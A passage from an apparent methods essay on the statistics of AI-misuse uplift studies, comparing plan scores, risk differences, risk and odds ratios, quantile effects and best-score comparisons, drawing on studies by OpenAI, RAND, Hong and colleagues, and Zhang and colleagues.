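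Scoring steps in order is another way to stop good work in one place from hiding a failure in another. In OpenAI's accuracy scores, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in that part of the task, because the later steps could not have succeeded. This can be too harsh if an attacker would quickly notice and fix the early mistake. Steps also differ in difficulty, so reaching step four is not twice as good as reaching step two. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more people in the AI arm than in the control arm reached almost every intermediate step, but no more of them finished.

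Time to completion has a true zero, so "half the time" is a meaningful ratio. It also captures a benefit that plan scores can miss. A member of one of RAND's teams said the AI model "just saves time", and a team that saved time without writing a better plan would have scored no higher for viability. But the time someone takes to submit a written answer means little unless the answer is good enough to use. OpenAI's participants spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each task with or without GPT-4, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 would have helped them reach a workable answer sooner. The measure is most useful when people work until they succeed, though researchers must then decide how to count those who never succeed.

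### When plan scores are worth using

Plan scores can change while success rates stay at zero, which is the strongest argument for using them. None of RAND's 12 teams wrote a satisfactory plan, so counting only satisfactory plans would have given 0% in both groups, however much AI had helped. If the same test, repeated with each new generation of models, gave average scores of 3, 4 and 5, developers would have a warning before anyone produced a workable plan. OpenAI intended its study as this kind of "tripwire".

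Plan scores are also relatively quick to collect. OpenAI's participants needed a median of about three hours each, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks. A written test can also cover acquiring materials or avoiding detection, which researchers cannot ask volunteers to actually do.

Written tests are safer than physical ones, but each participant may still learn something dangerous, and the answers are sensitive. OpenAI based its five tasks on different biological agents and processes so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. It also kept the number of participants low, partly to limit these risks.

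The main argument against plan scores is that a decision about release depends on how much more likely harm becomes, which a gain in points does not measure. A gain can reflect longer or more fluent writing, or improvements to a plan that still has a fatal error. It can also understate how much AI helps, because an attacker who gets stuck can ask for more help, while a grader sees only the finished plan.

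Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by carrying out harmless protocols with a range of scores, including low ones, and recording how many work. This would be feasible for the upper part of the curve, where some protocols succeed, but much harder for the lower part. If ten protocols with a score of 6 all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

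## Differences, ratios and odds ratios when success is rare

When the endpoint is success rather than the quality of a plan, a study produces two success rates, and researchers have to choose how to compare them. If *p*₁ is the success rate with AI and *p*₀ is the baseline success rate (the rate without it), the usual measures are:

- **Risk difference** = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- **Risk ratio** = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀
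- **Odds ratio** = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]

The names come from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness or a death. The table applies the formulas to two invented tasks.

| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 0.1% | 20% |
| Success with AI | 0.5% | 60% |
| Risk difference | 0.4 points | 40 points |
| Risk ratio | 5 | 3 |
| Odds ratio | 5.02 | 6 |

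AI helps more with the hard task when measured by the risk ratio, but more with the easier task when measured by the difference or the odds ratio. On the hard task, the odds ratio is almost the same as the risk ratio because nearly everyone fails, so dividing successes by failures gives nearly the same result as dividing them by the total. On the easier task, the odds ratio is twice the risk ratio. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* suggests that the two ratios are close when both success rates are below about 10%.

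The choice of measure also affects how people react to a result. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat patients depended on the measure used to report the benefit. It adds that newspapers mostly report relative effects. For the hard task, a newspaper could correctly report that AI makes success five times as likely, but 995 out of 1,000 people with AI would still fail.

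### The ceiling on ratios

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the risk ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *p*₀. The largest possible ratio is 10 with a baseline of 10%, 5 with a baseline of 20%, and 2 with a baseline of 50%. A safety rule that required extra safeguards only after a fivefold rise in the success rate could never apply to a task that more than 20% of people complete without AI, even if everyone succeeded with AI.

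Confidence intervals can extend past this ceiling. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, give an example in which 60 of 60 people in one group have the outcome, compared with 5 of 60 in the other. The ratio is 12, the highest possible with that baseline, but its 95% interval runs from 5.2 to 27.8. The interval may still be valid because the baseline is uncertain too, but a ratio of 27.8 would require a true baseline of at most 3.6%, less than half the observed 8.3%.

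The risk ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. On the hard task, AI multiplies the success rate by 5 but reduces the failure rate only from 99.9% to 99.5%, a ratio of 0.996. On the easier task, it triples the success rate and halves the failure rate. Counting failures instead of successes changes the sign of the risk difference and turns an odds ratio of 6 into 1/6, but the size of the effect stays the same on both measures.

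### Which measure a decision needs

A decision about how much harm a release would add needs the risk difference, because

expected extra successes = number of attempts × risk difference

With 1,000 attempts at each task, AI would add 4 successes on the hard task and 400 on the easier one. A small difference in success rate can still matter if there are many attempts. AI would add 4,000 successes over a million attempts at the hard task, but only 2 over five attempts at the easier one.

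The formula assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts. If AI also led more people to try the hard task, raising attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, successes would rise from 1 to 10, an increase of nine instead of four. An uplift trial cannot measure this change in attempts because researchers decide how many people attempt the task.

The reciprocal of the risk difference is the number of people who would have to be given AI to produce one extra success. That number is 250 on the hard task and 2.5 on the easier one. Doctors call the equivalent figure the number needed to treat. It is easy to understand, but Colnet and colleagues point out that it is awkward when the effect is uncertain, because it becomes infinite when the effect is zero. If the interval for the difference runs from −1 to 5 percentage points, the number could be −100 or lower, or 20 or higher.

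A risk ratio is useful when an analyst already has an estimate of the risk but doesn't know how many attempts it reflects. Suppose the annual chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000. If AI tripled each attempt's chance of success and the number of attempts stayed the same, the annual risk would rise to about 3 in 10,000. This calculation works only if the ratio comes from people and tasks similar to those behind the original estimate, or if there is good reason to think it would be the same for them.

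Few decisions depend directly on odds. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Anyone who knows the baseline can convert an odds ratio with a formula derived by Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ [1 + *p*₀ × (odds ratio − 1)]

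For the easier task, this gives 6 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 3.

Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate any of these measures. CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving relative and absolute measures together, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*.

### Applying a result at another baseline

Researchers usually choose tasks that some volunteers can complete, but a real attack may be much harder. An analyst may therefore need to apply a result from a task with a baseline success rate of 20% to one with a rate of 0.1%. Epidemiologists have long disputed whether ratios are more likely than differences to stay the same when the baseline changes.

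The risk ratio would carry over if AI helped with one step of a project and the other steps were independent of it. Tripling the chance of completing one step triples the chance of completing the whole project, whether people manage the remaining steps half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Colnet and colleagues give a medical example. Blood pressure treatment reduced the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in people at moderate risk, and from 1.5% to 0.9% in people at mild risk. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, but the risk fell by 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group and by 0.6 percentage points in the mild-risk group.

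They use Russian roulette to illustrate a case in which the risk ratio doesn't carry over from one group to another. Playing one round with one bullet in six chambers multiplies a person's chance of survival by 5/6, whatever other dangers they face. For someone who otherwise has a 1% risk of death, the risk rises about 17-fold. For someone with a 50% risk, it rises by only a sixth. AI would work similarly if it prevented a fixed share of failures, for example by explaining the one point on which people were stuck. The ratio of success rates would then vary between groups with different baseline success rates, even though the ratio of failure rates stayed the same.

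The table shows predicted success rates with AI at three other baselines, based on the trial in which AI raised success from 20% to 60%. Each row shows the predictions if a different measure stays the same.

| Measure that stays the same | Baseline 0.1% | Baseline 5% | Baseline 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (+40 points) | 40.1% | 45% | 90% |
| Risk ratio (3) | 0.3% | 15% | Impossible (150%) |
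| Odds ratio (6) | 0.6% | 24% | 86% |
| Ratio of failure rates (0.5) | 50% | 52.5% | 75% |

For 1,000 attempts at a task with a 0.1% baseline, the predicted number of extra successes ranges from 2 to about 500. The trial cannot show which prediction is right because it measured the effect at only one baseline.

Doi and colleagues argue that researchers should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They show that if the odds ratio stays fixed, the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common. With an odds ratio of 6, for example, the risk ratio is almost 6 at a baseline risk of 0.1%, 3 at 20% and 1.2 at 80%. They also analysed 140,620 medical trials and found that risk ratios varied with how common the outcome was, while odds ratios did not.

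The mathematical part of this argument is circular. If the risk ratio stays fixed at 3 instead, the odds ratio rises from about 3 at a baseline of 0.1% to 6 at 20% and 21 at 30%. The algebra shows only that the two ratios cannot both be constant when AI has an effect. The trials are better evidence, but they covered many different treatments, so they do not show that any one treatment has the same odds ratio at every baseline. Doi and colleagues also excluded trials in which either group had an event rate of exactly 0% or 100%, a rule that would exclude many studies of very difficult tasks.

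*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) raises a further objection to the odds ratio. If two groups have the same mix of people who respond to a treatment, that can explain why one of the risk ratios is the same in both, as in Russian roulette. It can explain why the odds ratio is the same only if the groups are so alike that every other measure is the same too. The odds ratio might still happen to be the same in both groups, but beliefs about how the treatment works give no particular reason to expect it.

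In *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) regard a constant risk ratio and a constant odds ratio as purely empirical assumptions. They propose a model in which people at moderate risk gain more than those at low or high risk. The same pattern is plausible for AI assistance, which may do little for people who are far from succeeding or who would almost certainly succeed anyway.

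Colnet and colleagues conclude that the risk difference is generally the easiest measure to apply to a new population, although the difference may change. They estimate it separately in each relevant group, then average the results using the new population's mix of groups. In the stroke example, the average reduction would be 4.3 points in a population split equally between mild and moderate risk, and about 1.3 points if 90% were at mild risk. Researchers need to account only for traits that change the size of the difference, whereas other measures generally also require traits that predict the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, this result holds only at some baselines, since a gain of 40 points is impossible when more than 60% already succeed. In misuse research, the method also cannot estimate the effect for skilled attackers if none took part in the trial.

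Comparing many studies could show how uplift changes with the baseline, but each study measures its baseline with error. If a control arm does badly by chance, the baseline looks low and the risk ratio looks high, which can make the two seem related when they are not. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* (Tran and Guolo, 2025) develops a correction for such errors in medical research. Uplift research has few comparable trials so far. Until it has more, analysts should show predictions under several assumptions, and favour a constant risk ratio only when there is evidence that AI helps with a separate step.

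### Why adjusted odds ratios differ

Two researchers can correctly calculate different odds ratios from the same data. The table adapts an example from *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021), replacing deaths with successes at a task.

| Participants | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
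| Experienced | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 40 points | 1.8 | 9 |
| Inexperienced | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 40 points | 5 | 9 |
| Everyone | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 40 points | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in both groups but 5.4 overall, even though the arms contain the same numbers of experienced and inexperienced people. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It happens because averaging success rates is different from averaging odds. With AI, the two groups have success rates of 90% and 50%, or odds of 9 and 1. The odds average 5, but the success rates average 70%, which corresponds to odds of 2.3. The overall risk difference and risk ratio, by contrast, are always weighted averages of the groups' figures.

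A logistic regression that adjusts for experience would estimate the odds ratio of 9, which compares people with the same experience. Without the adjustment, it would estimate 5.4, which compares the two arms as a whole. The adjusted odds ratio is generally larger, according to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024). *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that the gap also grows as the groups' baselines move further apart. In one of its examples, the odds ratio is 2.7 in each of two groups with baselines of 18% and 62%, but 2.2 overall.

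If one uplift study reports an odds ratio of 9 and another reports 5.4, the first AI system may therefore be no more helpful than the second. But non-collapsibility cannot make a helpful system look harmful, because it pulls the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, as *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains. It also has little effect when success is rare in every group, since odds ratios are then close to risk ratios. A low average success rate does not guarantee that success is rare in every group, because a few people or questions may have much higher rates than the rest.

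Reporting a difference alongside the odds ratio makes such results easier to interpret. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares ways of presenting an AI system's answers to people who must judge them. After adjustment for participant and question, people who saw only the solution had 28% lower odds of a correct judgement than people who saw the study's reference explanation (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.53 to 0.97). The unadjusted difference in accuracy was 7.3 percentage points in favour of the explanation (interval −2.6 to 17.0). Only the odds ratio is statistically significant, so the conclusion depends partly on the adjustment.

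### Few successes, or none

Risk ratios become unstable when hardly anyone in the control arm succeeds. Suppose 6 of 100 people succeed with AI. The table shows what happens as the number of successes among 100 controls changes.

| Successes without AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 points | 2 |
| 2 | 4 points | 3 |
| 1 | 5 points | 6 |
| 0 | 6 points | Undefined |

Each additional failure in the control arm raises the difference by 1 point, while the ratio goes from 2 to 3 to 6. In the last row, the ratio and the odds ratio are both undefined because they require division by zero. The difference in that row is 6 points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 12.5 points using Newcombe's method, which works even when one arm has no successes.

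Analysts often avoid division by zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each arm. In the last row, this gives a risk ratio of 13. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives 61. The data can rule out small ratios but can't set an upper limit, so the estimate depends mostly on how much the analyst adds.

A control arm with no successes is likely whenever the true baseline is very low. If 0.1% of people succeed without AI, a control arm of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no successes, and researchers would need 10,000 controls to expect ten. They could get more successes by using an easier task, but applying the result to a harder task with a lower baseline would add uncertainty.

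In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, both arms had some successes on every task, but the ratios were imprecise where successes were few. AI increased success at measuring RNA by a factor of 1.58, the largest ratio among the five tasks, but only 13 people succeeded at that task and the interval ran from 0.57 to 4.43. The difference was 3.8 percentage points (−5.6 to 13.4). For cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, the ratio was smaller but the difference was 13.6 percentage points. AI therefore appears to have helped most with measuring RNA if the tasks are ranked by ratio, but most with cell culture if they are ranked by difference.

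When nobody succeeds in either arm, as in RAND's study, where no plan was satisfactory, the difference is zero and the ratio and odds ratio are both undefined. In a small study, the confidence interval around that zero will be wide.

### "4.16 times more accurate"

Several of these problems affect the headline result of a study of computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. In the abstract, they report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the main text, they call this an odds-ratio interval and add that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment for variability.

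A rise from 5% to 17% is a difference of 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 3.4. At a baseline of 5%, the odds ratio converts to an accuracy of 18% and a risk ratio of 3.6, which is consistent with these figures. "Four times the odds of a correct answer" would therefore be accurate, but "four times more accurate" exaggerates the result somewhat, and would exaggerate it much more at a higher baseline.

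#### What the adjusted figures may mean

The 5% and 17% are unlikely to be simple averages of the participants' scores. The main text reports scores above 25% for novices with AI on seven of the ten tasks, and the only lower score it reports for them is zero. The appendix does not specify the model used to produce these headline figures. It does describe models for a separate analysis of what participants wrote, such as whether they expressed confidence or corrected errors. For yes-or-no outcomes in that analysis, Zhang and colleagues chose the risk difference as their main measure and preferred a model that accounted for differences between participants and between questions.

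If the accuracy figures come from a similar model, the 5% and 17% may describe a typical participant answering a typical question. Such figures can differ from ordinary averages. Suppose, for example, that novices without AI answer half the questions correctly 0.5% of the time and the other half 36% of the time, and that AI multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 on every question.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
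|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 points | 4.1 | 4.16 |
| Easier questions | 36% | 70% | 34 points | 1.9 | 4.16 |
| Question midway between them in log odds | 5% | 18% | 13 points | 3.6 | 4.16 |
| Average over all questions | 18% | 36% | 18 points | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The third row resembles the published figures, but the novices' average accuracy only doubles. Without a description of the model, readers cannot tell whether something similar happened in the real study.

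#### Who did which tasks

The headline also combines two kinds of experiment. Forty-seven participants had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on one long task. The other ten came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, and alternated between working with and without AI from task to task.

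Alternation lets researchers compare each person's work with and without AI, which reduces the influence of differences in ability. But the order was fixed rather than random, and someone could learn biology from an AI model and use that knowledge later when working without one. The ten participants worked on six of the eight task sets, which contained 206 questions. Their many answers cover the questions well, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general.

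#### Results on separate tasks

Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight task sets. The table shows the five tasks for which the text gives average scores for both conditions. The differences and ratios are calculated from those scores.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
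| ABC-Bench, fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| ABC-Bench, evasion task | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Undefined |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues call the roughly fourfold rise on the pathogen test the most extreme case. It is larger than the virology test's gain in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, says in a summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer and more complex tasks. The fragment task, which allowed up to five hours, does have the largest difference. But the largest ratio in the table comes from the virology test, which allowed an hour and a half per question, and the longest task showed no gain.

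Strict marking may explain part of the large ratio on the virology test. Test-takers must select every correct statement from a list, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose each question has five statements and people judge each one independently. If AI raised their accuracy on a single statement from 55% to 77%, their chance of getting all five right would rise from 5% to 27%. That is a ratio of 5.4 for whole questions, compared with 1.4 for single statements. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and novices with AI did better on that measure too.

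The exception was Long-Form Virology, a multi-part task that took up to 13 hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI helped less because every participant received the key scientific paper and so had to interpret the method rather than find it. The participants' instructions also omitted a required section. Even a perfect score with AI would have given a ratio of only about 1.7, because the novices without it already scored 58.2%.

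#### Experts and AI alone

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that have expert results. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% and experts 22.2%. On the pathogen test, novices scored 41.3% and experts 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 on each of these tests, so part of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time.

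AI models working alone outscored the novices they assisted on some tests but not on others. The models scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the models scored 60.5% and assisted novices scored 42.2%. On the pathogen test, the average model and the assisted novices scored almost the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, assisted novices scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. If the novices had simply submitted a strong model's answers, they would therefore have shown more uplift on some tests and less on others.

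## Average gains versus gains for the most capable participants

An average gain over all participants can be a poor measure of misuse risk, because a few successes by capable people may do most of the harm. Suppose that 80% of potential attackers have no laboratory training and 20% do. One AI system raises only the untrained group's chance of success, by 2.5 percentage points. Another raises only the trained group's chance, by 10 points. Each raises the overall success rate by 2 points. But if a trained attacker's success did 50 times as much harm as an untrained one's, the system that helps trained people would add 50 times as much harm as the other.

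Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. Yet most of the studies they discussed used convenience samples, people the researchers could easily reach through partner organisations or social media.

### Four quantities

There are at least four ways to look beyond the overall average gain, and they can give very different answers. The ten invented participants from earlier, A to J, had a mean gain from AI of 13.7 points. Suppose that H, I and J had laboratory training before the study.

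| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Can a trial estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect among people with training | (10 + 15 + 2) ÷ 3 | 9 points | Yes |
| Quantile treatment effect at the 90th percentile | 75 − 60 | 15 points | Yes |
| Difference between the best results | 82 − 80 | 2 points | Only for a stated number of people |
| Largest gain of any individual | 30 − 10 | 20 points | No, though it can set a minimum |

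A, B and C, the three weakest participants, gain the most, so a claim about "the largest gains" may not be about the most capable participants.

### Groups defined before the study

To estimate the effect on trained people, researchers compare trained people in the AI arm with those in the control arm. The comparison is fair because assignment doesn't affect anyone's earlier training. Smith's (2022) survey of economics research, *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, distinguishes moderators, which are traits the treatment can't change, from mediators, which it can. Laboratory experience before a trial is a moderator, while attendance during the trial is a mediator.

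The main difficulty in estimating gains for the most capable participants is that studies include few of them. If a tenth of 110 participants have training, each of two equal arms contains only five or six trained people. Even when the trained and untrained groups are the same size, researchers need about four times as many people to detect a difference between the groups' effects as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Randomising separately within each group at least guarantees that both arms contain trained people.

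Testing many groups also raises the risk of a false positive, as testing many outcomes does. Smith would like more researchers to predict from theory which groups will gain, and then test the prediction. Machine learning can search many combinations of traits, but it can't find a difference that depends on a trait nobody recorded.

Experts may also fail to identify the participants who gain most from AI. Smith describes a study by Bell and Orr, who asked staff in a US training scheme for home health aides to rate applicants' potential before random assignment. The ratings predicted how well applicants did but were poor at predicting how much the scheme helped them. A biosecurity expert asked to pick the most dangerous participants might likewise pick people who would do well with or without AI.

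### People at the same rank

A quantile treatment effect compares the two arms at the same rank. For the 90th percentile, researchers find the score that 90% of each arm do not exceed, and subtract the control arm's score from the AI arm's. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₀ are the scores at a given rank with and without AI, the effect is

*Q*₁(0.9) − *Q*₀(0.9)

Comparing a high percentile of scores between the group with AI access and the group without it can reveal a change at the top of the distribution that the average hides, if the endpoint is a graded score. With a yes-or-no endpoint, every percentile is either a failure or a success, so the difference between the groups' percentiles is uninformative.

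Estimating high percentiles also requires large samples. If scores follow a bell curve, researchers need about three times as many people to estimate the 90th percentile as precisely as the mean, and about 14 times as many for the 99th. A study of 20 people therefore provides almost no information about the top 1%.

In the ten-person example, the 15-point effect at the 90th percentile is also participant I's gain, because that participant ranks ninth both with and without AI. Reading a quantile effect as a particular person's gain requires assuming that AI doesn't change people's ranks, which economists call rank preservation or rank invariance. If AI instead reversed everyone's rank, so that A scored 82 with AI and J scored 30, the two sets of scores would be the same as before, but individual gains would be very different.

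| | AI preserves ranks | AI reverses ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 13.7 points | 13.7 points |
| Quantile effect at the 90th percentile | 15 points | 15 points |
| Largest individual gain | 20 points | 72 points |
| J's gain | 2 points | −50 points |
| People who score lower with AI | 0 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the gains | 5.5 points | 35.6 points |

A trial of any size shows only how scores are distributed in each arm, so it cannot distinguish between these columns. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) showed in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* that even an ideal experiment generally determines only the mean effect of a programme, not the median or the distribution of individual effects.

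It can, however, show that the effects vary. Gains vary least when participants keep their ranks, so the standard deviation of the gains in the example is at least 5.5 points. Smith recommends that every experiment report this minimum. Researchers can approximate it by calculating the quantile effect at each percentile and taking the variance of those effects. The corresponding maximum is usually too large to be useful.

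Quantile effects in a sample will differ somewhat by chance, even if everyone gains the same amount. To estimate how much, Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, drew pairs of random samples from the control group of a US job training experiment, where the true effect was zero. They then compared the variation between those samples with the variation between the real groups. For adult women, they easily rejected the hypothesis that training had the same effect on everyone.

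*On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) discusses a weaker assumption, rank similarity, which allows a person's rank to differ between conditions by luck, as long as the person has the same chance of each rank in both. This is more realistic, because people's performance varies from day to day, but the quantile effect no longer equals each person's gain.

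Both assumptions are doubtful for AI assistance. Success without AI may depend on reading scientific papers carefully, while success with AI may depend more on asking good questions and noticing bad answers, and the same people may not be best at both. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the backgrounds of the top scorers in each arm. If trained biologists make up half of the top tenth in the control arm but only a tenth of the top tenth in the AI arm, AI has probably changed which participants score highest.

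### How many people succeed because of AI

Individual gains are easier to analyze when the outcome is success or failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%. If these were the shares of people who completed a task, the population would contain up to four types of people. The table shows the two extreme ways the population could be divided among them.

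| Type of person | If AI hinders nobody | If AI hinders as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without AI | 5% | 0% |
| Succeeds only with AI | 12% | 17% |
| Succeeds only without AI | 0% | 5% |
| Fails with or without AI | 83% | 78% |

In both columns, 5% succeed without AI and 17% succeed with it. AI can cause at most 5% of people to fail, because only 5% would have succeeded without it. Between 12% and 17% of people therefore succeed only because of AI. The success rate rises by 12 points in either case, but who succeeds is uncertain.

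Kallus (2022) proves the general result in *What's the Harm?*. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with AI, the share of people AI hinders is at least the larger of 0 and *p*₀ − *p*₁, and at most the smaller of *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁. Adding *p*₁ − *p*₀ to either limit gives the corresponding limit on the share AI helps. If the success rate is one half both with and without AI, AI might affect nobody, or it might help half the population and hinder the other half. The range is much narrower when success is rare, and if nobody succeeds without AI, the share AI helps equals the success rate with AI.

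Knowing people's backgrounds can narrow the range further. Suppose that a tenth of people have training, and AI raises their success rate from 50% to 80%. AI raises everyone else's from 0% to 10%. The overall rates are still 5% and 17%. AI can hinder at most 20% of the trained people, since only 20% of them fail with it, and it cannot hinder anyone else, since none of them succeed without it. AI therefore hinders at most 2% of the whole population and helps between 12% and 14%.

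These limits apply only if the success rates are exact. In a trial with 100 people in each arm, a 95% interval for the 12-point increase would run from about 3.5 to 20.5 points, so sampling error would matter more than the unknown mix of people.

With graded scores, the range is often wide. Given their scores, AI could have helped anywhere from four to all ten of the invented participants. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) derives such limits for scales with up to eight levels, but notes that some researchers object to quantities that depend on how each person would do in both conditions. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) shows that repeated measurements of the same people can make the limits much tighter under plausible assumptions. An uplift study could collect such data by giving all participants a similar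 task before assigning them to groups.

#### A minimum for the largest gain

A trial can sometimes show that at least one person gained a lot. Suppose five people with AI score between 60 and 80, and five without it score between 20 and 40. If nobody gained more than 19 points, everyone in the AI arm would have scored at least 41 without AI, which is above every score in the control arm. The AI arm would therefore have to contain the five people who would have scored highest without AI. Random assignment would put all five in that arm in only 1 of 252 possible draws, so somebody almost certainly gained more than 19 points.

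Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, extend this reasoning to the second-largest effect, the third-largest and so on. They applied it to a comparison of 20 people exposed to benzene with 20 similar people who were not, treating exposure as if it had been randomly assigned. They were 90% confident that benzene had damaged, or would damage if they were exposed, the chromosomes of at least 15 of the 40 people.

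The method gives no useful upper limit on how much any one participant gained, because a single enormous gain might hardly change the overall pattern. Misuse researchers can therefore use it to find evidence that AI greatly helped someone, but not to rule that out.

### The best of ten and the best of fifty

The best score in a group tends to rise with the number of people tested, so comparing the best result in each arm can mislead about how much AI helps the most capable attackers. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten people will score 65.4 on average, and the best of 50 will score 72.5. If a study put 50 people in the AI arm and ten in the control arm, AI would appear to raise the best score by about 7 points even if it had no effect.

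RAND's study of attack plans had eight teams using AI models and four using only the internet. Even if AI had made no difference, there would have been a two-thirds chance that the best of the 12 plans came from a team with AI. RAND's main comparison used mean scores, which are not biased by unequal group sizes.

Arms of equal size remove the bias but leave a lot of noise. With ten people in each arm and no effect of AI, the difference between the two arms' best scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with 4.5 for the difference between their means.

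The effect on the best score can also depend on how many participants are in each arm. In an invented example, AI raises the mean score from 50 to 55 but reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 8, perhaps because it helps weak participants more than strong ones.

| People in each arm | Average best score without AI | Average best score with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.6 | 64.3 | 2.7 |
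| 10 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 77.5 | 77.0 | −0.5 |

A study with ten people per arm would on average find that AI improves the best result, while one with 200 per arm would find that AI makes it slightly worse. Both findings would be correct because the expected best of ten and the expected best of 200 are different estimands. The best of ten is a sensible estimand if the threat is a group that can try ten plans and use the best one. Researchers can estimate it even from large or unequal arms by repeatedly drawing ten people at random from each arm and averaging that arm's best scores.

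### Top scorers are not a subgroup

Another way to study capable participants is to compare the top-scoring half of each arm. In one chart, Zhang and colleagues show the average for the top 50% of performers alongside the average for everyone. This describes the upper part of each arm's scores but does not measure AI's effect on the more capable half of participants, because AI can change who is in the top half.

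Suppose half the participants are skilled and score 60 with or without AI. The other half are unskilled and score 30 without AI and 80 with it. The top half of the control arm is then the skilled participants, who average 60, while the top half of the AI arm is the unskilled participants, who average 80. The top halves differ by 20 points, although AI adds nothing to skilled participants' scores and 50 points to unskilled participants' scores.

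The difference between the top halves validly summarizes how the two distributions differ, and it equals the average of the quantile effects over the upper half of the ranks. Interpreting it as the gain for capable people again requires assuming rank preservation.

Comparing the AI arm's top half with the whole control arm is a worse mistake. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top half averages about 8 points above the mean, so this comparison would show an uplift of about 8 points even if the AI did nothing. To measure how much AI helps strong participants, a developer should identify them before assignment, for example with a preliminary test.

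### Do novices or experts gain more?

Novices might gain more than experts because a chatbot can supply in minutes much of the knowledge that novices lack and experts already have. Experts could instead benefit more because they can ask more precise questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out good advice, whereas a novice may follow a plausible mistake and make no progress.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference, because novices start from a lower success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% for novices is larger as a ratio than a rise from 40% to 60% for experts, but smaller as a difference.

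In the Argentine experiment on business writing, people with less education gained more from the chatbot. There is less evidence about who gains more on tasks related to misuse. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, accuracy rose more for biologists than for students, though neither gain was statistically significant after correction. Only the biologists had the version without refusals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version.

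Zhang and colleagues' more recent study cannot settle the question because its experts had only the internet, not AI. They scored 22.2% on the virology test, so they would have needed 44.8% with AI to gain as many percentage points as the novices. They would have needed more than 100% to improve by the same ratio, so the novices would have gained more by that measure however much AI helped the experts.

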